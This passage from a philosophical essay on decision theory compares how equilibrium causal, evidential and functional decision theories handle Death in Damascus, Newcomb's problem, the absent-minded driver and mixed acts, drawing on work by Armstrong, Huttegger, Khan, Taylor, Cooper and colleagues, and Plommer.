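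Murder Lesion works in the same way. With the illustrative figures used earlier, Mary reaches equilibrium with a 30% probability of shooting and a 25% probability of having the lesion. She still believes that 60% of people who shoot have the lesion, so her probability of both shooting and having it is 18%. It would be 7.5% if the two were independent.

Independence comes in when the agent rates its acts. The two scores, 1,000*y* for staying and 999 − 1,000*y* for fleeing, use only the total probability that Death is in Aleppo, and neither includes the probability of any combination of act and state. But suppose we average the two scores, weighting each by the probability that the agent performs the act, which is how Skyrms defines the status quo:

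(1 − *x*) · 1,000*y* + *x* · (999 − 1,000*y*) = 1,000(*x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*) − *x*

This is Armstrong's formula. The products in it come from weighting the agent's ratings by its choice probabilities, and they don't express a belief that the act and the state are independent.

The agent can run the loop without the average, by comparing the two acts' scores directly. When there are two acts and the agent might perform either, an act scores above the average exactly when it scores above the other act. The agent therefore reaches the same equilibrium without calculating any number that depends on the product table.

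So the agent can consistently use the correlation to form its beliefs and disregard it when judging what each act would cause. People often reason this way. A sailor who sees the barometer fall concludes that a storm is likely, but she doesn't expect to prevent the storm by pushing the needle back up.

The sailor's case differs from the agent's because pushing the needle breaks the connection between the barometer and the weather, so the new reading is no longer evidence about the weather. Fleeing to Aleppo leaves the agent's connection with Death intact, so Death will be there too. An evidentialist can therefore agree with the sailor and still object to how the agent in Damascus rates its acts. That is an objection to CDT's standard of evaluation, and it doesn't show that an agent who uses the standard has contradictory beliefs.

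### A rating of 499.5 for an agent that expects to die

A critic who grants all of this can still object that, against Death, the status quo can't be what the agent expects to get from the problem as a whole, though that is the natural way to understand it. The agent rates staying and fleeing at 499.5 each, but it is certain that it will get either 0 or −1. Armstrong calls −999/2000 the "true" expected utility, and the agent should agree if he means what it can expect to receive.

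The EDT scores match the agent's forecast. Staying scores 0 and fleeing scores −1, and their average, weighted by the choice probabilities, is −0.4995. By the law of total expectation, this weighted average equals the payoff the agent expects in every decision problem, including Death in Damascus.

The causal scores needn't match what the agent expects overall. If Death were right only 60% of the time, the agent would have a 40% chance of survival and would expect about 399.5, but at equilibrium it would still rate both acts at 499.5. The gap can also arise without a predictor. Mary rates shooting and refraining at 0 but expects −4.2 overall, because there is a 30% chance that she will shoot, and shooting would be worth −14 on average to someone who did it.

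The causalist answers that an act's causal expected utility measures what the act would bring about and is not meant to forecast what will happen.

- **Staying** scores 0.4995 × 1,000. All of this comes from the possibility that Death is in Aleppo. The agent believes that if Death is there, it will itself flee to Aleppo, so this part of the score concerns what would have happened if it had stayed instead.
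- **Fleeing** scores 0.5005 × 999 − 0.4995 × 1. The large term comes from the possibility that Death is in Damascus, in which case the agent believes that it will in fact stay. Only the small term, half a unit of wasted fare, concerns a case in which it expects to flee.

Nearly everything in the two ratings therefore concerns alternatives to what the agent will actually do. The man can consistently be certain both that he will die tomorrow and that there is a city where he would have lived. The 499.5 he gets by averaging over the two places Death might be summarises how much good each act would do, given that he doesn't know which city is safe.

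This seems a good reply, but if 499.5 isn't a forecast, the agent mustn't use it as one. It would be foolish to pay 400 to take part in the problem just because both options are rated at 499.5, and a bettor could try to exploit an agent that mistook the rating for a forecast. The agent needs the belief table to judge how well it is likely to do, and the causal ratings to choose between its acts. The critic may also ask why an agent should be guided by how well it would do in combinations of act and state that it is certain won't occur. The causalist will answer that comparing options always involves considering acts one won't perform. But one can usually imagine taking another option without supposing that an infallible predictor has made a mistake.

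### When self-knowledge removes the correlation

If Death is a distribution predictor, the product table is correct, and an agent that knows its own choice probabilities learns nothing more about the guess from its act. The agent actually has about an even chance of surviving. It rates each act at 499.5, and that is also the payoff it expects.

The *tickle defence* of EDT is an attempt to show that something like this holds for rational agents in general. To explain the name, Huttegger supposes that you feel a tickle exactly when the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once you have noticed whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the million. In statistical terms, the tickle *screens off* the act from the state.

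Real predictors don't cause convenient tickles, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute. As with the smoking lesion, he assumed that any common cause of the choice and the prediction works through the agent's beliefs and desires. He called a proposition describing these a *metatickle*. If *T* is the metatickle, then

P(state | act and *T*) = P(state | *T*)

An evidentialist who knows *T* therefore takes both boxes, as a causalist would. Richard Jeffrey, who developed modern EDT, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and that once it knows these, its act gives it no further evidence.

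David Lewis objected that this covers only fully rational agents, if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge. Other people also need to make decisions, and some can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories. Whether ordinary people can apply a theory is a separate question, and CDT is demanding too, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship.

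That is a reasonable reply to Lewis, but it doesn't help with an outcome predictor. Suppose the agent leaves the decision to an external random device, as Armstrong proposes, and the predictor foresees how the device will behave. Even if the agent knows everything about its own mind, it may learn where Death is only when it sees the device's result.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how deliberation would produce the necessary self-knowledge. Skyrms tried to model the process and found that an evidentialist could get stuck before reaching that self-knowledge.

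In Newcomb's problem, write P(M | one) and P(M | both) for the probabilities that the million is there given each act. The score under EDT for taking one box, minus the score for taking both, is

1,000,000 · [P(M | one) − P(M | both)] − 1,000

An evidentialist therefore prefers one box as long as the two probabilities differ by more than 0.001. Huttegger starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which give scores of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. As in Joyce's loop, the agent shifts its choice probabilities towards whichever act currently scores higher. If the two conditional probabilities never change, it becomes more and more confident that it will take one box.

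To represent the metatickle, Skyrms assumed that the difference between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent then starts to lean towards one box. As it becomes more confident, the difference falls to 0.001, where the two acts tie. If the agent leans any further towards one box, taking both looks better and it moves back. It therefore stays at the tie, almost sure that it will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". CDT says taking one box is a mistake, so the two theories still disagree.

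Huttegger instead assumes that the difference shrinks as the agent continues to reflect, however confident or undecided the agent is. The higher conditional probability falls and the lower one rises until they are equal, and they stay equal after that. He calls this the *independence dynamics*. A tie no longer stops deliberation, because the agent keeps learning about itself while its two acts have the same score. Once the difference drops below 0.001, taking both boxes becomes the better option. The agent always ends up certain that it will take both, though it may lean towards one box for a while first.

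Huttegger's reason for the change is persuasive. While acts and states are still correlated, more thought might uncover something relevant, and it would be odd for a careful agent to stop just because its options currently have the same score.

In the simplest version of the model, though, the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes but gives even odds that the million is there. Huttegger calls this an artefact of requiring the two conditional probabilities to add up to 1. He shows that, without this requirement, one can add a plausible rule that makes an agent who is sure of taking both boxes also sure that the opaque one is empty. Which of these beliefs the agent holds makes no difference to its choice in Newcomb's problem, but it would in Damascus.

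### Khan's test in Damascus

Khan runs Huttegger's model on a version of Death in Damascus in which surviving is worth 10 and the fare costs 1. Her agent is also an evidentialist. Staying scores 10 · P(Aleppo | stay), and fleeing scores 9 − 10 · P(Aleppo | flee), where "Aleppo" means that Death is there. The acts tie when

P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee) = 0.9

Above 0.9 the agent prefers to stay, and below it the agent prefers to flee. Khan calls the set of points where the acts tie the *plane of indifference*.

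In Newcomb's problem the preferred act depends on the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities. The independence dynamics reduces that difference to zero, so an agent that begins by preferring one box must eventually change its mind. In Damascus the preferred act depends on the *sum* of the two probabilities, which needn't change as they converge. In a version of the dynamics that Khan considers plausible, which she calls *shortest-path independence*, the probabilities move towards each other by equal amounts and meet at their average, so their sum stays the same.

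Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about either act. The conditional probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99 and meet at 0.5:

| | P(Aleppo given stay) | P(Aleppo given flee) | Score for staying | Score for fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| After deliberation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

Staying is better by exactly 1 throughout, so the agent becomes certain that it will stay. If Death were right about 99% of the people who stay but only 80% of those who flee, the sum would be 0.81, and the agent would become certain that it would flee. Either way, it does what EDT would have recommended before it started deliberating.

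Joyce's agent remains undecided. It settles where the total probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, which requires a 0.449 probability of fleeing if Death is 99% reliable. (Khan gives 0.474, but her payoffs imply 0.449, and her argument doesn't depend on the figure.) The evidentialist can end deliberation with the same choice probability only if the conditional probabilities don't take the shortest path and the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds, or if it starts with that probability and never changes it. Khan reasonably calls such a reconciliation forced.

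Her result also leaves the agent with odd final beliefs. It began by thinking it had a 99% chance of dying, and after some reflection it thinks its chances are even, yet it is now certain that it will stay in Damascus. Even odds are wrong for either kind of predictor, because an outcome predictor that is right 99% of the time will almost certainly be in Damascus, and a distribution predictor that knows the agent is certain to stay will be there too.

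This is easy to fix for a distribution predictor by letting the two conditional probabilities move towards the agent's current probability of fleeing as well as towards each other. Once they are equal, the agent evaluates its acts with a single probability that Death is in Aleppo, and that probability follows the agent's own inclination. This is the loop of equilibrium CDT. If the agent adjusts continuously, it settles at a 0.45 probability of fleeing, and the product table correctly describes its prospects. EDT and equilibrium CDT then agree about Damascus as well, provided Death has access only to the agent's inclinations.

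Huttegger accepts that reflection won't remove the correlation if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent makes decisions, but he regards this situation as peculiar. In his terms, an agent *acts with integrity* if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. An agent that has fully reflected and still finds its act correlated with the prediction must think that something else is influencing its choice.

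That may well be peculiar in Newcomb's problem, but in Death in Damascus it happens to every agent that reaches equilibrium against an outcome predictor. The two acts tie, so something other than the agent's beliefs, its desires and the rule of maximising expected utility must determine which one it performs. Huttegger notes that one can supply a tie-breaking rule, and that such rules matter in unstable problems like this one. But the agent can remain at equilibrium only if it doesn't know how it will break the tie, while Death, who is never wrong, must have foreseen how it will. Death's guess will therefore still be correlated with the agent's choice, however well the agent knows its own beliefs and desires.

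## What the update leaves out

At equilibrium, the agent's probability of fleeing, *x*, equals its probability that Death is in Aleppo, *y*. But when the agent compares fleeing with staying, it holds *y* fixed. In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, Armstrong objects that although *x* and *y* are correlated, "small changes in x don't correlate with small changes in y".

### Two slopes

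Let *x* be the probability that the agent performs some act, *y* the probability that the predictor guesses that act, and U(*x*, *y*) the expected payoff when the act and the guess are drawn independently with those probabilities. Suppose *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the dependence function. If the predictor matches the agent's probabilities exactly, *f*(*x*) = *x*.

One can then ask in two ways whether a higher *x* would be better:

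Causal slope = ∂U/∂*x*

Full slope = ∂U/∂*x* + ∂U/∂*y* · *f*′(*x*)

Here ∂U/∂*x* is the rate at which the payoff changes with *x* while *y* stays fixed, ∂U/∂*y* is the rate at which it changes with *y* while *x* stays fixed, and *f*′(*x*) is the rate at which *y* changes with *x*.

Equilibrium CDT uses the causal slope. It varies *x* while holding *y* fixed, and only then requires that *y* = *f*(*x*). An agent that first substitutes *f*(*x*) for *y* and then varies *x* gets the full slope, which is the causal slope plus the effect of *y* on the payoff times the response of *y* to *x*.

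Joyce can reply that nothing is missing, because *x* isn't one of the agent's options. The agent chooses between fleeing and staying, and *x* is only its belief about which it will do. The causal slope is the score for one act minus the score for the other, whereas the full slope compares dispositions by measuring how much better an agent with a slightly higher *x* would do, given that the predictor would have guessed differently about such an agent.

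Arntzenius can't use this reply as easily, because he is inclined to think that to make a decision is to end deliberation with certain choice probabilities. If the agent decides on those probabilities, we can fairly ask how well it would have done with different ones.

### Average Death

To isolate the missing term, one needs a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities and to nothing else. A distribution predictor does this, and Armstrong calls his version Average Death. It draws its city independently of the agent's act, so the formula for the expected payoff is correct:

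U(*x*, *y*) = 1,000(*x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*) − *x*

The causal slope is 999 − 2,000*y*, which is zero at the familiar *y* = 999/2000. The update leaves out the term 1,000 − 2,000*x*. Adding this term and setting *y* equal to *x* gives the full slope, 1,999 − 4,000*x*, which is zero at *x* = 1999/4000.

| | Probability of fleeing | Expected payoff against Average Death |
|---|---|---|
| Causal slope is zero | 0.4995 | 499.5 |
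| Full slope is zero | 0.49975 | 499.500125 |

At equilibrium the agent is slightly more likely to be in Damascus than in Aleppo, by 0.5005 to 0.4995, so it would do better if Average Death went to Aleppo a little more often. A higher probability of fleeing would bring that about, in the sense that Average Death leans the same way as the agent, but equilibrium CDT does not count this in favour of fleeing.

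The loss is about a hundredth of a cent if the payoffs are in dollars. An agent that tossed a fair coin would do exactly as well as the equilibrium agent, because 0.5 and 0.4995 are equally far from the optimum.

In his withdrawn post, *Statistical Death in Damascus*, Armstrong mistakenly gave 1999/4000 as equilibrium CDT's answer. This is FDT's answer for this predictor, so he concluded that the two theories give the same answer here. He described equilibrium CDT as a version of FDT that could handle only cases where the act and the guess are probabilistically independent.

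Differentiating before equating the probabilities barely changes the number, but that conclusion no longer holds. Against Average Death the joint distribution is a product, and equilibrium CDT still misses the optimum, because it accounts for the agent's and the predictor's probabilities being equal but ignores that they would change together. Its shortcoming against Death is different, because Death's guess matches the act itself.

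### A case where the gap is large

A gap of a hundredth of a cent does little to recommend a theory of choice, but it is small only because the two cities are almost equally good places to escape to.

Suppose instead that the fare is free, that escaping by fleeing pays 1,000, and that escaping by staying pays only 200. (This variant is invented for illustration and isn't Armstrong's.) The predictor is Average Death again, and

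U(*x*, *y*) = 1,000*x*(1 − *y*) + 200(1 − *x*)*y*

The causal slope is 1,000 − 1,200*y*, so the acts have equal expected payoffs when *y* is 5/6. The equilibrium agent flees with probability 5/6, and its expected payoff is 1,200 × 5/6 × 1/6, or about 166.67. If we set *y* equal to *x* before maximizing, the expected payoff is 1,200*x*(1 − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 300 when *x* is ½.

The equilibrium agent can't stay at ½ because, with even odds on where Average Death is, fleeing scores 500 and staying scores 100. The agent therefore leans towards fleeing, which makes Average Death more likely to be in Aleppo. Fleeing still looks better, so the agent leans further, and it stops only when Average Death is so likely to be in Aleppo that the larger prize no longer makes fleeing the better option. By then the missing term is −800, so each extra percentage point of fleeing is lowering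 the agent's expected payoff by about 8.

Raising the prize for fleeing hardly helps the equilibrium agent. If the prize is *a*, the agent's expected payoff is 200*a*/(*a* + 200), which stays below 200 however large *a* is. The best available expected payoff is (*a* + 200)/4. With a prize of 10,000, the agent expects about 196 when it could have expected 2,550.

The agent knows how Average Death works and correctly forecasts its own payoff as 166.67. It also knows that agents who flee half the time do much better. But whenever it compares the two acts with *y* fixed, it finds no reason to flee half the time.

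### Newcomb's problem

The missing term is largest in Newcomb's problem. Let *x* be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box, and *y* the probability that the predictor guessed that it would. The expected payoff is

U(*x*, *y*) = 1,000,000*y* + 1,000(1 − *x*)

The causal slope towards taking one box is −1,000. This slope doesn't contain *y*, so updating *y* can't change it, and equilibrium CDT takes both boxes, as plain CDT does. With a perfect predictor, the agent ends with $1,000. Adding the missing term of 1,000,000 makes the full slope +999,000, so an agent that counts the whole dependence takes one box and ends with $1,000,000.

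For a predictor that is right with probability *r*, whichever option the agent takes,

*y* = *rx* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*)

and *y* changes by 2*r* − 1 for each unit of change in *x*. The full slope is then 1,000,000(2*r* − 1) − 1,000, which is positive when *r* is above 0.5005.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Causal slope | Missing term | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.5005 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
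| 0.75 | −1,000 | 500,000 | 499,000 |
| 0.99 | −1,000 | 980,000 | 979,000 |
| 1 | −1,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 |

These figures hold for both kinds of predictor because the payoff is a simple sum. At 0.99, the full slope equals the difference between the two options' EDT scores.

The full slope and EDT can give different results. Against Average Death, an evidentialist who knows its own choice probabilities settles at 0.4995, as equilibrium CDT does. To reach 0.49975, it has to evaluate the probabilities themselves, by asking what payoff to expect on learning that it has a given *x*.

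Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer use this standard in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They call a set of choice probabilities a *policy*, and call a policy *ex ante* optimal if the expected payoff conditional on having it is as high as possible.

### Choosing at the same time, or committing in view

Both slopes have a natural use in game theory. Suppose two travellers want to avoid each other. Each gets 1,000 if they end up in different cities and pays 1 for going to Aleppo, and neither can see what the other does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither traveller would gain by changing only her own. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each goes to Aleppo with probability 0.4995, which is the answer equilibrium CDT gives. If they could agree beforehand on one probability for both to use, they would choose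 0.49975.

The missing term here is the effect of one traveller's probability on the other's payoff, which a traveller concerned only with herself ignores. With the prizes of 1,000 and 200, each goes to Aleppo with probability 5/6, and they go to the same place so often that each expects less than 200.

Now suppose that a single agent sets the dial on a wheel to *x*, then spins the wheel to determine whether to flee. Average Death reads the dial, sets its own wheel to the same number and spins it. The agent's choice of *x* now causes *y* to equal *x*, so even a plain CDT agent uses the full slope and sets the dial to 0.49975. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction and in a way the predictor would detect.

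The best dial setting depends on what the observer does with the information. If Death read the dial and went to the more likely city, the agent would do best to set it to 0.5, which gives an expected value of 499.5 wherever Death goes.

Causally, the man in Damascus is choosing simultaneously with his predictor, since nothing he does tonight will alter Death's appointment book. He would have wanted to use the full slope if he had been able to set his dispositions beforehand, where Death could see them.

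That may not help him much. Cooper and colleagues point out that CDT's advice about commitment depends on when the agent commits and how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent would still take both boxes at every point in its life. We could imagine the agent choosing its genes before birth, but an agent that doesn't already accept the full slope has little reason to care what it would have chosen then.

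FDT includes the missing term without relying on an earlier commitment, because the prediction depends on the same output that an FDT agent is choosing.

### An agent that might be the simulation

Causal effects alone can also restore the missing term if the predictor works by simulating the agent. If the simulation is good enough, the agent can't tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulated one. Cooper and colleagues trace versions of this idea to several authors, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006.

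In Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. The real agent's choice only determines whether it also gets the $1,000. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half should therefore rate taking one box higher than taking both by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

This is half the full slope of 999,000, because the agent averages the causal slope from one possibility with the missing term from the other. It is positive because the full slope is, so the agent takes one box.

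The same reasoning works for Average Death, since running the agent once with fresh randomness is one way to pick a city with the agent's own probabilities. If the agent is real, fleeing beats staying by 999 − 2,000*y*. If it is the simulation, its choice determines where Average Death goes, and sending Average Death to Aleppo beats sending it to Damascus by 1,000 − 2,000*x*. Averaging the two and setting *y* equal to *x* gives half of 1,999 − 4,000*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0.49975, so the agent settles there.

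The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's payoff. A simulated agent that cared only about what happened to itself would have no reason to help the real agent find a million dollars. The agent must also be uncertain whether it is real or simulated. If the real agent could recognise that it was real, perhaps from a detail that the predictor couldn't reproduce, it would take both boxes.

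A less reliable predictor raises the question of how much probability the agent should give to being simulated. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time and starts by tossing a fair coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Only the real agent chooses on heads, while both the real agent and the simulation choose on tails.

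This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" think she learns nothing about the coin by waking, so the probability of heads is still 1/2. "Thirders" think each possible waking should count equally, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

A halfer facing this predictor assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Both take one box, by margins of 249,250 and about 332,667. But only the thirder's margin always has the same sign as the full slope. If we vary how often the predictor runs the simulation, the thirder switches to one box at an accuracy of 0.5005, where the full slope turns positive, and the halfer switches at about 0.501. The difference is tiny in this example, but the choice of credences can change the decision.

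### The absent-minded driver

Economists had already worked through the same issue without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

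He can therefore only choose a single probability *e* of leaving at whatever exit he comes to. If he could use different probabilities at the two exits, his expected payoff would be

U(*e*₁, *e*₂) = (1 − *e*₁)(1 + 3*e*₂)

If the probability of leaving is *e* at both exits, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*e* − 3*e*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *e* = 1/3. Never leaving is worth 1, and tossing a coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

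Suppose the driver plans to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, and he comes to one. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. He assumes that he will follow the plan if he reaches another exit.

- **Leaving now** is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- **Driving on** is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, since someone who drives past the first exit can expect 2 if he keeps to the plan at the next.

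The two options tie, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in problems of this type, a plan that is optimal at the outset remains acceptable if the agent holds his other choices fixed and weighs his possible positions in this way.

But if he expects his other self to copy any change he makes now, the only plan he would stick to is leaving with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19. He adds the missing term to the slope twice, once because he might be at the second exit now and once because he assumes that his choice at the first exit also settles what he does at the second.

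An agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation faces the same danger. It can treat its choice as affecting either the payoff directly or the prediction, depending on whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Or it can treat its choice as determining both at once, as FDT does, but it shouldn't combine the two approaches.

Piccione and Rubinstein considered the example a paradox because the driver seems to have reason to change his plan although he has learned nothing new. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but deny any inconsistency. On their view, the driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, not what he does at the other exit.

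Piccione and Rubinstein reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that this assumption is plausible but not compulsory. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

This is very close to Armstrong's complaint about equilibrium CDT. But the driver loses nothing by holding his other self fixed, because he also gives weight to the possibility that he is that other self. The agent in Newcomb's problem does lose by doing this if it is certain that it is the real chooser.

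Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to come first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is the optimal plan. But Piccione and Rubinstein note another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, which the actual driver can't achieve because he can't arrange to behave differently at the two exits. If one models an agent and its copy as separate players, one must therefore also require that they act alike.

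The result also depends on how the driver forms beliefs about which exit he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a second rule for this, which corresponds to the halfer's. Under the optimal plan, it gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 4/3 and driving on has one of 5/3, so the driver would abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein also show how to exploit someone who uses this rule. Suppose a man is equally likely to be on a road with one stop or a road with two, and all the stops look alike. At each stop, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the road with one stop and costs him $1 otherwise. He still thinks the two roads equally likely each time, so he always accepts. Half the time he wins $1.10, and half the time he loses $2. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim to know which rule is right.

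Even with the thirder's beliefs, the driver's ratings can mislead him about his prospects. At the bar, he values the trip at 4/3. On the road, he rates both options at 8/5, although he already knew he would reach an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) note in *The Forgetful Passenger* that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

### How far the repair extends

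Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) applies the driver's lesson to Newcomb's problem and other prediction puzzles. In a "memoryless" environment, the agent must act on its current observation alone, as the driver does. UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, calculated at the outset. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is the thirder's rule for forming beliefs.

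Taylor considers a small shift of probability from one action to another. The resulting change in expected payoff is a sum over all the occasions on which the agent might face the same observation. Each term is the gain from switching actions on that occasion with everything else held fixed. The thirder's probabilities weight these occasions by how often they are likely to arise, so a CDT agent with those probabilities computes the same sum, apart from a constant factor. If the agent preferred a different action, the policy could be improved and so wasn't optimal.

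Applying this to Newcomb's problem requires assuming that the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to any predictor whose probabilities vary smoothly with the agent's. A policy passes their test exactly when the full slope towards every action is zero or negative. The agent assigns some probability to being the predictor's guess even if nobody has run a simulation, and that probability reflects how strongly the guess responds to the agent's policy.

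The mathematics is sound, but the beliefs seem less natural here than when there are real simulations. Infinitely many sets of probabilities satisfy the authors' definition, and all of them approve the same policies. An agent could hardly find out which set is correct by learning more about its situation. The authors openly look for beliefs that justify good policies, and a committed causalist may reply that an agent's beliefs about where it is shouldn't depend on which policies they would justify.

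The test also approves some bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea must either cooperate with her twin Theodora or defect. Theodora wakes twice, the second time with no memory of the first, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. At each waking, Theodora chooses as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea's policy and followed the majority five times in six.

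Three policies pass:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available, but the second is the worst. The second passes because a curve's slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The first passes because, when Dorothea is certain to defect, one simulation that cooperated would be outvoted by the other two. Taylor compares such failures to games between players with the same goal, who can all be stuck at an inferior equilibrium because none of them can improve the outcome alone. An agent that wants the best policy must therefore compare the ones that pass.

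Also, not every optimal policy passes once one relaxes the assumptions. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a counterexample in which the driver's possible positions no longer divide into fixed groups whose members he can't tell apart. This would happen, for instance, if he recognised the first exit when he was there but at the second was unsure which one he had reached.

Predictors that respond abruptly are also a problem. If the predictor filled the opaque box only for an agent *certain* to take it alone, the dependence function would jump at *x* = 1, and the full slope would not exist there. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable rule for assigning probabilities to one's possible positions will make CDT approve the optimal policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself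 that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

They also assume that, once the policies are fixed, each chooser draws at random, independently of the others, and they show that their results fail without this assumption. Average Death meets the condition but Death does not, because Death foresees the draw that decides where the man goes. If an agent still treated Death's draw as independent of its own, adding the missing term would move the agent from 0.4995 to 0.49975. It would still put its chance of survival at about one half and would be slightly more likely to pay for a journey that can't save it.

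## Random choices, and who can foresee the draw

In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because deciding on one makes the other look better. The man could instead toss a coin to choose between them. This is a *mixed act*, an option in which a random device with stated probabilities determines the choice. If some mixed act were ratifiable, he could decide on it and have no reason to change his mind.

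### Mixed acts as a cure for instability

Game theorists have long relied on mixed acts, because a player whose opponent is trying to outguess her often does best to be unpredictable. Arntzenius and Wallace both apply the idea to choices that someone has predicted, Wallace in *Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games* (2010).

Arntzenius is uneasy about what a mixed decision is. He says that if the agent had a chance device and could set its dials, it would face "a different decision situation", in which each setting was a separate pure act. He also says that people hardly ever have such a device, in their brains or anywhere else. This is why he prefers to identify a mixed decision with the agent's final choice probabilities. But the issue is easier to see if the agent does have a device, so suppose it has a wheel.

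Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tests the proposal on a game show. There are two closed boxes, A and B, and the contestant may open one. The host has put $100 in the box he predicted she would not open. Opening A earns her an extra $10 whatever is inside.

| | $100 is in A | $100 is in B |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | $110 | $10 |
| Open B | $0 | $100 |

This is Death in Damascus with different numbers. The two boxes have the same causal expected utility, 55, when the probability that the money is in A is 9/20.

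Suppose first that the host knows only the contestant's choice probabilities, and puts the money in A with the same probability that she will open B. She decides to spin a wheel that selects A with probability 11/20. She can infer that the money is in A with probability 9/20, so opening A, opening B and spinning the wheel all score 55. She has no reason to change her mind, so the mixed act is ratifiable.

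Plommer's own host responds more abruptly, putting the money in B if her probability of opening A is above 11/20 and in A if it is below, and randomising only at exactly 11/20. The result is the same. Arntzenius would exclude such a host because he thinks no physical system with continuous dynamics could respond so abruptly.

The solution therefore seems to work against a predictor who knows only the probabilities. But Death foresees where the man will actually go, even if the man spins a wheel to choose.

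### When averaging gives the wrong score

Plommer argues that Arntzenius always miscalculates the expected utility of a mixed act, and that Wallace does so in one case, by averaging the scores of the pure acts it might lead to. Whether averaging is correct depends on what determines which pure act the agent performs.

In one of his examples, you can bet $10 on a boxing match. You think the champion has a 70% chance of winning. At the odds offered, the expected value is −$1.60 for a bet on the champion and $2 for a bet on the challenger. If a fair coin decides which bet you make, the expected value is the average of the two, $0.20. Averaging is correct here because the coin toss is independent of who wins the fight.

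In another example, you are adopting two brothers, Tom and Tim, from an animal shelter. The staff will toss a coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs. You want to bet $100 on Tim's species, and a bet on either species would be fair. A friend proposes that you bet Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and bet Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. The expected values of the two fair bets average to zero, but you are certain to lose $100 because the brothers belong to the same species.

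If the host foresees the wheel's outcome, spinning it is like letting Tom decide. The box the wheel selects will be empty, so a contestant who is sure she will spin it expects $10 with probability 11/20 and nothing otherwise, which gives spinning a score of 5.50. Opening either box outright still scores 55, because she would sometimes open the box the wheel would not have selected, which contains the money.

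Plommer also shows that the averaging method leads to a contradiction. If it were correct, a contestant who was sure to spin the wheel would have to think there was about a 25% chance (9/20 × 11/20) that she would open B and find the money there. But she is certain that she won't find the money in any box she opens.

This is the product table again. An undecided agent doesn't have to believe it, because the agent can compare the two cities without averaging their scores. But once the wheel is an option, the average is supposed to be the wheel's score, and this would be correct only if the product table were true.

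Plommer generalises the point to every problem with two acts, neither of them ratifiable, in which the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed. Write U(A | B) for the score of A in the eyes of an agent who is sure it will do B. If a mixed act M leads to A with probability *p* and to B otherwise, then

U(M | M) = *p* · U(A | A) + (1 − *p*) · U(B | B)

U(A | M) = *p* · U(A | A) + (1 − *p*) · U(A | B)

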